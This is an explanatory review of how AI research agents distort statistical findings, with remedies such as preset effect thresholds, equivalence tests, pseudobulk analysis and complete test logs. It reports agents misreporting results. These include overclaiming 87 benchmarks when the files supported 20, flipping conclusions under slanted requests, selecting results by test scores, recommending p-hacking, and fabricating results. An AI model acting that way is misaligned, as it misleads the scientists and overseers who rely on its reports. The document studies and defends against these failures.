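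Peters and Chin-Yee give an example of this kind of loss. An abstract reported that disinformation had "strong detrimental effects" on beliefs about climate change (effect size −0.16) and on feelings about climate action (−0.33). ChatGPT-4 wrote that disinformation "significantly undermines" these beliefs and left out both numbers, so a reader of the summary cannot question whether −0.16 is strong. In another example, ChatGPT-4o turned an association with an "incrementally lower risk" of diabetes into a statement that healthy choices significantly lower the risk.

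Distortions also pass from one model to the next. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the cancer abstracts in plain language, then asked three models to rate the treatments from the rewritten versions alone. The three models still rated the treatments' benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin.

Both studies concern summaries of papers for human readers. The same thing may happen inside research agents, but this is an inference, and agents differ in that a developer can require every entry in the memory to include an estimate and an interval. The logs of a run would settle this. If the memory contains effect sizes but the report doesn't, the agent drops them when it writes up the findings, not when it passes the findings along.

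Gunsilius and colleagues found a loss of this second kind. Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant leads for multiple testing, but they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding. Only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings included the corrected value in the opening, which is the part people are most likely to read.

### Selection steps that reward good results

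Some research agents have a built-in step that scores several experiments and picks one to develop or report. If that step gives impressive results higher scores, the system will favour them regardless of what the language model has learned about statistics.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this in two open-source machine-learning research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, compare versions on the validation data, and use the test data once at the end to estimate how well the chosen version works on new cases. Choosing a version by its test score spoils that estimate, just as choosing an analysis by its p-value spoils the p-value.

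The experiment used an invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the agents could not have seen the answers in training. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on all three parts of the data. They reversed the order of the test scores, giving the best candidate the worst score and the worst candidate the best, and left the scores on the other two parts unchanged. Each agent made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

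| Candidate chosen, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the
worst candidate had the best test score, the AI Scientist v2 chose it almost half the time. The workshop version of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* calls this failure "positive result bias", and the full paper calls it "post-hoc selection bias". Preferring a high test score is reasonable in itself, since the score is meant to predict performance on new data. The mistake is giving the selection step any access to test scores, and then reporting the winner's score as if no selection had taken place.

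Luo and colleagues also tested for a more deliberate bias, in which an agent reports only the measure that makes its results look better. They gave the agents two equally good measures of accuracy, one weighted towards sequences with many shapes and the other towards sequences with many colours, and added errors to the test labels so that one measure looked worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended instead on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure looked worse. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it substituted measures of its own for the two it was given.

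The evidence that agents cherry-pick test datasets is mixed. When The AI Scientist v2 had access to the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, so some apparent cherry-picking may be an arbitrary preference for the datasets listed first.

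None of these experiments involved p-values, so applying their results to statistical significance is an inference by analogy. The two agents date from 2025, and their selection steps are specific to their designs. If the explanation is right, hiding the final results from the selection step should reduce the bias. The cause would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in the writing, if reports still led with the most impressive results.

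### The user's wording

A request can suggest which answer the user would like. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured separately how such hints affect an agent's estimates and its conclusions. They had agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the analysis 20 times with a neutral request and 20 times with a confirmatory request, which told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

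| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates in a run that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but its conclusions reversed, so anyone who checked only the regressions would have found little wrong. In one confirmatory run, the agent played down a non-significant result on its main test and instead counted how many smaller estimates were in the expected direction.

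Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that lacked a decision rule, a statement of what results would count as support. Their counts suggest that missing rules explain only part of it. With the neutral request, Claude Code included a rule in 11 of its 20 plans and found support for the hypothesis in none of those 11 runs. With the confirmatory request, it included a rule in eight plans and still found support in at least six of those runs. Some of the rules had become easier to satisfy, so having a rule offered little protection when the agent running the analysis wrote it after reading a slanted request.

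The request told the agent to select favourable results, so the change may also reflect instruction following rather than any intent to deceive, as *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the paper, warns. A subtler hint had much less effect. When the prompt only told the agents that they believed the hypothesis, Claude Code found support in 5 of 20 runs and Codex in 4, which is within the range of chance.

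Other studies disagree about how much framing affects agents' numerical results. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions on data from four published studies with null or near-null results, and some requests led to inflated estimates. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents personas for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona.

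That improvement seems at odds with the findings of *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026), which tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers and prices, where the true effects were known. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion from a neutral request were often the ones most easily swayed by hints about the desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model recognises a larger number of defensible ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the user wants. If so, more capable models will not necessarily be more reliable. The persona results, however, suggest that developers can train out at least the cruder forms of the problem.

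How a request is framed explains which conclusion an agent favors better than it explains why the agent would treat significance as importance. Framing may still contribute to that mistake, because a request to discover something implies that there is something to discover, and a significant p-value is the easiest way to show that the search succeeded. This is a guess, and it would look wrong if agents promoted trivial results just as often when the request said that finding nothing important was acceptable.

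### Not knowing what size matters

Most fields have a conventional threshold for p-values, usually 0.05, but there is no general threshold for how large an effect must be to matter. A change of one unit may be trivial in one blood test and dangerous in another, and specialists often learn the difference from experience without writing it down. The dataset rarely contains this information, and the user may not think to supply it. An agent without it can still calculate whether a result is statistically significant, and may judge the result by that instead.

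The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial. In the Kosmos evaluation, an expert rejected a claim about membrane lipids partly because they couldn't tell whether the shift was large enough to matter. If the report lacked the information needed to judge that, the agent may have lacked it too.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. In the multiple-choice experiments by McShane and colleagues, many models changed their answer about which drug was more likely to work when the p-value moved from 0.049 to 0.051. Answering required no medical knowledge, since the models were given the recovery rates, which stayed the same. The spin results also suggest that ignorance isn't the only cause, because models that could identify spin were still influenced by it. An agent may likewise be able to state what effect size matters in a field but fail to use that knowledge when it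 writes a report.

Asking the agent about effect sizes separately, with no results in view, would help to show whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to apply it. If its answers are poor, it lacks the knowledge. If they are good but its reports still lead with trivial effects, it isn't applying what it knows, and supplying a figure may not be enough.

### Ordinary overclaiming

A simpler explanation for much of this evidence is that agents may exaggerate their findings in general, as people do, and significant results may just be the ones they most often have to exaggerate. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a compiler paper written by Claude Code. The paper claimed an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the accompanying files supported only 20, a mismatch unrelated to any p-value. The study suggests that agents may compensate for weak experiments by inflating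 their claims.

Human analysts don't set a high standard, as the spin in medical abstracts shows. In the immigration project, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Given a neutral request, agents did about as well as people on that question. Eight of 72 human teams (11%) concluded that the hypothesis was supported, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 15% of Codex's. But the hypothesis was fixed in advance, so the agents didn't have to decide which of many findings was worth reporting, the step where Kosmos had trouble.

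Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by language models as in summaries of the same medical articles by human experts. Those experts were specialists writing for doctors, and university press offices might have made broad claims more often.

If agents confuse significance with importance, they should promote a trivial effect more when a larger sample makes it significant, and their overclaims should cluster around significant results. If they simply overclaim, they should inflate non-significant results and results without p-values about as much as significant ones. The multiple-choice experiments fit the first prediction, while the spin experiments and the compiler paper fit the second. Both faults probably exist, and they need different remedies. Telling an agent what size of effect matters would not stop it from claiming to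 have run 87 benchmarks when it had run 20.

To test whether agents confuse statistical significance with importance more often than people do, a researcher could ask agents and human analysts to write up results with the same effect size but different sample sizes. A larger sample justifies more confidence that the effect exists, so stronger wording about the evidence would be reasonable, but calling the effect more important would be a mistake.

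## Setting the smallest effect that matters

An agent that can't tell which effects are large enough to matter needs a threshold to compare them with. This threshold, the smallest effect of interest, is the effect size below which a result would change no conclusion or decision. A scientist sets it before the agent sees the data, and the agent then compares every estimate with it as well as with zero.

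The threshold should be set before the analysis is run, because anyone who has seen the results can choose one that suits them. As the immigration experiment showed, an agent can also loosen its own rules when the request is slanted, so the agent that runs the analysis shouldn't set the threshold. If the scientist has no figure in mind, a separate agent without access to the dataset can search the literature for one, and the scientist can approve or change it.

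### Choosing the threshold

The clearest basis for setting the smallest effect that matters is a decision and its costs. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform, give the example of a school district considering a reading app. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and teachers' time. Anyone can check this reasoning, and the district can lower the threshold if the licences get cheaper. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) similarly defines a practically significant effect as one large enough to justify using the treatment in the real world.

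Most agent runs are exploratory and usually end in a decision about follow-up work rather than a purchase. If confirming a finding would take a laboratory three months, its scientists can ask how large the effect would have to be to justify that time. Their answer will be rough, and another laboratory's might differ.

In some fields, specialists already agree on how large a change has to be to matter. For symptoms and ratings, researchers can ask people whether they noticed a change, then measure how far scores moved among those who noticed a slight one. *Is a Mean Difference of 0.46 Relevant?* (2023), which looks for a threshold for ratings of how attractive websites are, cites work on these "anchor-based" methods. Such a threshold comes from outside the dataset, and specialists will recognise it. But applying a threshold for individuals to an average can mislead. If half the patients on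 a drug improve by 10 points and the rest don't improve, the average gain is 5 points, which is below a threshold of 8 even though half the patients passed it.

For a claim about a mechanism, scientists can base the threshold on causes the field already accepts. If an agent might propose that some protein drives scarring in the heart, they can look up the effects of proteins known to do so and set the threshold at some fraction of the weakest effect. This works even when no decision depends on the claim, and an agent can gather the figures in a literature task before the analysis starts. But published estimates of effects tend to be too large. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials, which estimated that significant results exaggerate the effect on average. A threshold based on inflated figures will be too high and will exclude real causes. It may also exclude small effects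 that point to large ones. For example, a genetic variant that barely changes the level of a protein may reveal a target that a drug could change much more.

Where there is a decision to make, it should take priority, because a comparison with other causes gives nobody a reason to act.

### When there is no basis for a threshold

Sometimes nobody can say how large an effect has to be to matter. An invented threshold is worse than none, because the agent will apply it as strictly as a real one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, reports exclusion bounds instead. An exclusion bound is the smallest effect size that the data rule out in both directions, given by the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. In one comparison, the estimate was −0.088 standard deviations and the bound was 0.174, so the data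 ruled out effects of 0.174 or more in either direction. The study doesn't call the effect negligible, because nobody had decided beforehand that 0.174 was too small to matter. It treats a result with a bound of 0.427 as inconclusive.

The large imaginary study in the first section rules out effects of 0.03 standard deviations or more, while the small one rules out only effects of 0.77 or more. A report can give these bounds and let readers apply their own thresholds.

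Many researchers fall back on the convention that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. That convention doesn't depend on what is being measured or how the result will be used, so an agent that uses it should say so in the report.

The minimum detectable effect is a poor substitute for the smallest effect that matters. It is the smallest true effect that a study can detect with a given power, often 80%. At 80% power it equals about 2.8 standard errors, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In the large study it would be 0.018, and the trivial difference of 0.02 would count as large enough to matter. Scientists can sensibly choose the effect first and then collect enough data to detect it, but they can't work out which effects matter from how much data they have.

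Choosing a threshold after seeing the data requires different methods. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) builds these methods from e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid even when researchers check their data repeatedly and use what they see to decide when to stop. For a routine agent run, writing down the threshold before seeing the data is much simpler.

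### Tests that use the threshold

Let θ be the true effect, d the estimate, SE its standard error and Δ the threshold. Three tests use the same data but have different null hypotheses.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | θ is exactly 0 | The effect is not exactly zero |
| Minimum-effect | θ is between −Δ and Δ | The effect is larger than the threshold |
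| Equivalence | θ is Δ or more, or −Δ or less | The effect is smaller than the threshold |

The minimum-effect test measures how far the estimate lies beyond the threshold Δ instead of beyond zero. For a positive estimate d with standard error SE, the test statistic is (d − Δ)/SE. If it exceeds 1.96, the whole 95% confidence interval lies above Δ.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, and statisticians abbreviate it to TOST. One checks whether the data rule out effects of −Δ or lower, and the other whether they rule out effects of Δ or higher:

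(d + Δ)/SE > 1.645 and (Δ − d)/SE > 1.645

Both tests have to succeed, so running two requires no correction. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. *Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018) notes that many analysts allow only 2.5%, which calls for a 95% interval.

Equivalence tests come from biostatistics, where companies use them to show that a generic drug reaches the blood in about the same amounts as the original. *Automatic Passenger Counting* applies them to devices that count passengers, and notes that type I and type II errors switch roles. Under an ordinary test, a manufacturer that wants to show its device is accurate benefits from a small trial, because a few measurements seldom reveal a fault. Under an equivalence test, the manufacturer has to collect enough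 data to rule out a large fault. An agent that wants to report "no difference" should have to do the same. Kosmos did not do this when it ruled out an explanation in the mouse-cooling study.

These tests need more data than ordinary ones. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, showing that it isn't zero takes about 390 people per group for 80% power. Showing that it is larger than 0.1 takes about 1,570, because halving the gap quadruples the required sample. For equivalence with a threshold of 0.1, the 90% interval can't fit between −0.1 and 0.1 unless each group has more than about 540 people. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,700 per group, even if the true difference is zero.

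### Three verdicts

An agent can turn the intervals into a verdict on each result:

- **Matters:** the whole 95% interval lies beyond the threshold, on one side of zero.
- **Too small to matter:** the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and Δ.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

"Matters" here refers only to size. A result can earn it and still be implausible or old news.

The table shows the verdicts for the two imaginary studies and for two more results with 550 people per group. The threshold is 0.1 standard deviations, which for men's height would be 7 millimetres.

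| Result | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Ordinary p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large study | 0.02 | 0.008 to 0.032 | 0.010 to 0.030 | 0.0016 | Too small to matter |
| Small study | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.77 | 0.07 | Undecided |
| Third study | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.013 | Undecided |
| Fourth study | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.40 | below 0.0001 | Matters |

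The large study's estimate is more than 12 standard errors below the threshold, so there is hardly any doubt that the effect is too small, even though it is statistically significant. An agent that ranked these results by p-value would put the large study second. If it used the verdicts instead, it would lead with the fourth study, list the small and third studies as worth collecting more data on, and report the large study as a well-established near-zero effect.

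Many gene studies list only genes whose change is significant and whose estimated change exceeds a set size. The third study would pass both tests, with a p-value of 0.013 and an estimate above 0.1, even though the true effect could be as small as 0.03. The size test doesn't account for this uncertainty because it uses only the estimate.

Whether an effect is large enough to matter depends on the purpose behind the threshold. In the Facebook experiment, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.013 to 0.027 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.1, the effect is too small to matter. If someone argued that 0.01 was enough on a platform of that size, the same effect would be large enough to matter.

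McShane and colleagues object to cut-offs in general, and these verdicts have one too. A 95% interval that starts at 0.101 gets "matters", while one that starts at 0.099 gets "undecided". This cut-off is at least based on the size of the effect and has a stated reason that people can dispute. Still, an agent should use the verdicts to sort results and always print the estimate and interval beside them. It should calculate all three in code and store them in its shared memory, so that the effect size reaches the report.

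### A large shift in mice, a small one in membranes

One of the Kosmos interpretations that experts refuted shows why the threshold needs the right units. In the cooling study, researchers switched on neurons that lower body temperature in mice. They let some of the mice cool and kept others warm. Kosmos then calculated what share of a common class of membrane lipids contained polyunsaturated fatty acids, which help keep membranes fluid in the cold.

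In the examples in their supplement, Mitchener and colleagues report a share of 0.3100 ± 0.0041 in the cooled mice, 0.2999 ± 0.0093 in the warm ones and 0.3063 ± 0.0063 in the untreated controls. Kosmos called the shift "modest yet coherent" and took it as a sign of an adaptation that could help preserve membrane function.

The difference is one percentage point. The ± values are probably standard deviations, because Kosmos described the difference as significant, and if they were standard errors, the difference would be only about one standard error. If they are standard deviations, the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, seven times the conventional "small effect". With six cooled mice and five warm ones, an ordinary test then gives a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points.

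Both descriptions of the size are correct. Laboratory mice of the same age in the same housing vary little, so a small change can be large compared with the differences between them. But the fluidity of a membrane depends on what the membrane contains, not on how much the mice vary.

The expert's objections were mostly about this physical question:

- It was unclear without further statistics whether the difference was meaningful, and it might not be large enough to preserve membrane function at low temperatures.
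- The controls fell between the two groups, which argued against an important mechanism.
- Membranes have many components, and other changes could be larger or could cancel this one out.
- Polyunsaturated fats differ in how much they contribute to protective molecules, so the claim needed a breakdown by type.

The expert added that the part about protective molecules could still be correct if the relevant fats turned out to be rising. The control figures raise another doubt, because most of the gap comes from a low value in the warm mice, which an adaptation to cold doesn't explain by itself. The cooled mice were 0.37 percentage points above the controls, and the warm mice were 0.64 below them.

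A biologist could have set a threshold before the run, perhaps based on how much the same lipids change in hibernating animals. The verdict would have been "too small to matter" with a threshold of 3 percentage points and "undecided" with a threshold of 1 point. Without a threshold, we can say that the share was probably 0.1 to 2.0 points higher in cooled mice, but the effect on their membranes is unknown.

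Thresholds in standard deviations are also less reliable in small samples, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. The lipid difference is 2.5 standard deviations using the cooled mice's standard deviation, but 1.1 using the warm mice's. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that analysts can't just define the threshold in observed standard deviations and then run the usual test, and develops procedures for standardised effects. Raw units are easier to use where they mean something to specialists.

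Large raw numbers can also mislead agents. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 21 problems that required a biological conclusion from measurements of individual cells, and found that they often treated large values as important. One problem asked whether a single family of signals dominated the communication between human and monkey cells in an embryo. Agents often named the family with the most interactions, although no family clearly dominated once the analysis accounted for the direction of the signals and the make-up of the database. Only 2 of 50 attempts passed. Setting a threshold for a raw count requires a baseline, such as the number of interactions of each kind in the database.

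### Why counting cells as subjects produces tiny p-values

Every verdict relies on the confidence interval, which will be far too narrow if the agent counts repeated measurements of one subject as separate subjects. Cells from one mouse share its genes, its history and the day someone processed its tissue, so they resemble one another more than they resemble cells from other mice. A thousand cells from one mouse therefore provide little information about mice in general. Treating them as a thousand independent subjects is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication.

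Suppose each group has three mice, with 100 cells measured per mouse, and differences between mice account for 10% of the variation in the measurement. The groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations.

| | Counting cells | Counting mice |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size per group | 300 | 3 |
| Standard error | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| p-value | 0.0002 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval | 0.14 to 0.46 | −0.45 to 1.05 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.1 | Matters | Undecided |

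A threshold gives no protection here, because the wrong sample size produces the wrong verdict. More cells make it worse. With k mice per group, m cells per mouse and a share ρ of the variation lying between mice, the correct standard error is

√(2(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)/k)

Raising m shrinks only the second part. With 1,000 cells per mouse, the correct standard error falls only from 0.27 to 0.26, while the p-value calculated using the number of cells as the sample size falls to about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

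In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets. They checked the results against separate measurements of whole samples of the same cells, the best available guide to which genes had really changed. The six most accurate methods all combined the cells from each animal or person into one "pseudobulk" sample before testing. This advantage disappeared when the team ran the same methods on individual cells, or combined cells at random rather than by animal or person.

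The team also took untreated samples from 14 studies and split them at random into two groups, so there was no real difference between the groups. Methods that compared individual cells produced far more false positives than pseudobulk methods, and the false positives clustered in hundreds of recognised biological categories. An agent could easily look up those categories and write a convincing explanation of a difference that doesn't exist. In simulations, adding animals or people reduced false discoveries, while adding cells increased them.

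In laboratory tests on injured mouse spinal cords, Squair and colleagues checked 19 genes that only one of the two methods had picked out. They confirmed five of the six genes from the pseudobulk method and three of the 13 from the method that compared individual cells. The sample is small, but the result agrees with that of the random splits. The most widely used software compared cells by default in 2021, so an agent that copied standard code from that period would make the same error.

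In the Kosmos paper, Mitchener and colleagues support a claim about Alzheimer's disease with a p-value of 2.75 × 10⁻⁹² for a decline in a group of genes, using published data on single neurons. They used a rank test, which would need at least 300 observations to reach that value even if the two groups didn't overlap at all, so the test must have counted neurons rather than people. The decline may well be real, but the p-value doesn't show how consistent it is from person to person.

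Statisticians have disagreed about the best remedy. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, by Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), showed that cells from the same individual are correlated and that ignoring this leads to false conclusions. A mixed model can account for the correlation by estimating the variation within and between individuals separately. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods in single-cell RNA-sequencing*, Murphy and Skene (2022) corrected what they saw as flaws in that team's comparison, reran it and found that pseudobulk methods did better than mixed models. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions from multi-subject single-cell RNA-seq* ranked the two approaches the same way but found that both reduced false discoveries. Pseudobulk is also much faster. It took minutes,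 while the mixed models that Squair and colleagues tried averaged 13.5 hours per cell type even on reduced datasets. Pseudobulk is therefore probably the better choice for an agent that runs hundreds of analyses.

### Checking the unit of replication

Agents have found this kind of analysis difficult. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 394 problems in single-cell analysis. The models averaged 27% on comparisons of gene activity between groups, the lowest score of any category, and 70% on routine rescaling of the data. The models date from early 2026 or before, and the scores don't show how many failures came from counting cells.

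Developers can give an agent an explicit rule. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, describe a library of 163 instruction files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. One file tells the agent that three mice with 100 cells each make a sample of three. Kassis and colleagues did not test whether the files improve an agent's work, so a scientist should still check the result:

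1. **Find out what received the treatment.** Kassis and colleagues' rule is that the replicate must be at the level of randomisation. If the school district assigned whole classes to the reading app, the sample size would be the number of classes, however many pupils they contained.
2. **Count the subjects.** Compare the number of different animals or people in each group with the sample size in the test's output. If the output has 300 and the dataset lists three mice, the test is wrong.
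3. **Ask whether the p-value is possible.** A rank test on ten people per group can't produce a p-value below about 0.00001.
4. **Recalculate with one value per subject.** For gene activity, this means adding up the counts from all cells of one type in each sample, as *edgeR v4*, a paper on a widely used analysis package, describes. For repeated readings of blood pressure, it means averaging each person's readings. If the verdict changes, keep the new one.

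*Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, a study of the rare inflammatory disorder Behçet's disease, shows how to repair an analysis that compares individual cells. The study acknowledged the problem with its cell-level comparison and labelled the results a "discovery screen". It then averaged each gene's expression within each donor, tested again, and checked the main findings in two other datasets with one sample per person.

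When a study compares conditions within each person, such as diseased and healthy neurons from the same brain, the agent should calculate one difference per person and test those differences, so ten people provide ten data points. If the dataset doesn't show which donor each cell came from, the agent can't calculate a valid interval for the difference between groups, and the verdict is "undecided" however small the p-value.

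## Fixing the question and counting every test

The confidence interval behind each verdict is valid only if nobody chose the result because it looked impressive. Claude Code broke this condition when it reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019) in a dataset that Kucharski had filled with random numbers. The dataset covered 100 imaginary people, each with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, and every pattern in it was due to chance.

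Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons the agent had made. The agent said it had run about 25 tests. It multiplied the p-value of 0.019 by 25, got 0.475 and concluded that nothing in the dataset held up. But when Kucharski opened a new session with the same data and asked for interesting patterns, the agent reported several. It said that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), and that more screen time went with fewer daily steps in young adults but more in people over 70. It also explained why each finding mattered.

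This was one informal trial, but it agrees with the no-effect simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues. The agent could correct for multiple testing, but did so only when Kucharski asked. Correction would not have caught every false positive, because eleven variables make 55 pairs, and a p-value of 0.0001 multiplied by 55 is still only 0.0055. If the test's assumptions held, a p-value that small should appear by chance in about one such dataset in 180, and the surest way to show that it is a false positive is to collect new data.

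### What to write down before the run

A written plan takes away choices that an agent could otherwise make after seeing the results. Besides the smallest effect of interest, it should fix:

1. The outcome, as one measurement at one time, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks.
2. The comparison, including how the agent decides who belongs to each group.
3. The exclusions, including what counts as an outlier.
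4. The model, meaning the statistical test, the control variables and what counts as one subject.

Agents can still reach different conclusions when only the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate are fixed. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but let them choose which data to exclude and which statistical model to use. In 4,946 runs on three datasets, agents often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On a question about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, but the disagreement persisted among the rest.

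Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Agents encouraged to look for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents, depending on the dataset. They did this through the analysis choices left to them. In a trial of programmers, they removed outliers more often, and in data on football referees, they were less likely to account for repeated observations of the same player. The most extreme instruction explicitly encouraged p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant), so these gaps are larger than ordinary use would produce. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

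A plan also needs a date that nobody can change. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of language models, stored a digital fingerprint of its scripts before opening the test data, and its analysis stops if a file no longer matches its fingerprint. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relied on timestamps in its own code repository, which it acknowledges is weaker than registering the plan with a third party. It also discloses two departures from the plan. Departures are sometimes sensible, and disclosing them lets readers judge whether they favoured the result.

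For an agent, the plan should include the model version and the exact prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends specifying both, and disclosing pilot tests, in studies that use agents as participants. Pilot tests also matter when agents analyze data, because trying five prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and keeping the best result raises that chance to as much as 23%.

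These precautions are still rare. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists three steps that current systems most often omit: checking whether a study has enough statistical power, registering the main comparison in advance, and disclosing every test attempted.

### Keeping some data out of reach

Many people use an agent to explore, and a complete plan leaves little room for that. The usual compromise is to divide the data. The agent explores one part freely and proposes a few candidates. The scientist then fixes the exact test for each candidate and runs it once on the other part.

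Suppose an agent finds eight false positives while exploring. If it retests all eight on new data at the 0.05 threshold, 0.4 of them will pass on average, and 0.2 will pass with an effect in the same direction as the original. Dividing the threshold by eight keeps the chance of even one false confirmation below 5%.

Splitting a dataset into exploration and confirmation sets reduces statistical power. If the full dataset has 80% power to detect an effect, half of it has only 51%. All the data from one subject also has to go in the same set. If one mouse's cells are divided between the two, the confirmation data partly repeats the exploration data.

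Telling an agent not to look at the held-out data is weak protection. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program controls which data reach the agent's script. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that if an agent accidentally trains a model on the validation data, the p-values will be artificially low and no statistical correction will fix them afterwards.

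Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* points out that if an agent checks them repeatedly and revises its method each time, they become part of the search. The strictest remedy, used in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), is to freeze each candidate before collecting a fresh sample for it. In practice, occasional reuse may do limited harm. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies of reused machine-learning benchmarks that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

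An agent may already know the answer when it analyses a famous dataset. Some of the agents in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs recalled published findings about the referees instead of analysing the data, so holding back half of that dataset would not have made that half unseen. A new or unpublished dataset is better. Mitchener and colleagues checked one of Kosmos's discoveries, about ageing neurons in mice, in a dataset from another research group. The pattern was the same but the changes were smaller. They attributed this to differences in how the two groups measured gene activity. That is possible, but effects picked for being large also tend to shrink in new data.

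Commercial pressure makes it easy to treat exploration as confirmation. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that people running product experiments asked an agent questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. If the treatment has no effect, there is still a 19% chance that at least one of four separate weeks will be significant, and a four-week experiment contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods. The company now audits finished sessions. People may look anywhere in the data when hunting for a bug, but they should base the decision to launch on the measures and duration they chose before the experiment began.

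### Why the log needs abandoned tests

Any correction for multiple testing depends on knowing how many tests were run. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) notes that work with an AI assistant leaves no record of that number by default, because the assistant doesn't remember earlier prompts or mention the versions of an analysis that someone has already tried. The software that runs the agent's code should log every test automatically. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this log. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases that the benchmark's developers inspected.

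Each entry should record the data, exclusions, model, estimate, interval and p-value, even if the agent didn't use the result. If the agent abandoned the analysis, the entry should also record why. In the heart-scarring study, Kosmos tried to check whether a protein and the scarring shared a genetic cause. The check failed because of formatting errors in the data, and Kosmos switched to another method, which gave strong support. Human analysts later reached the same conclusion. Without a log, readers couldn't tell whether an agent changed methods because its code crashed or because the result was unfavorable.

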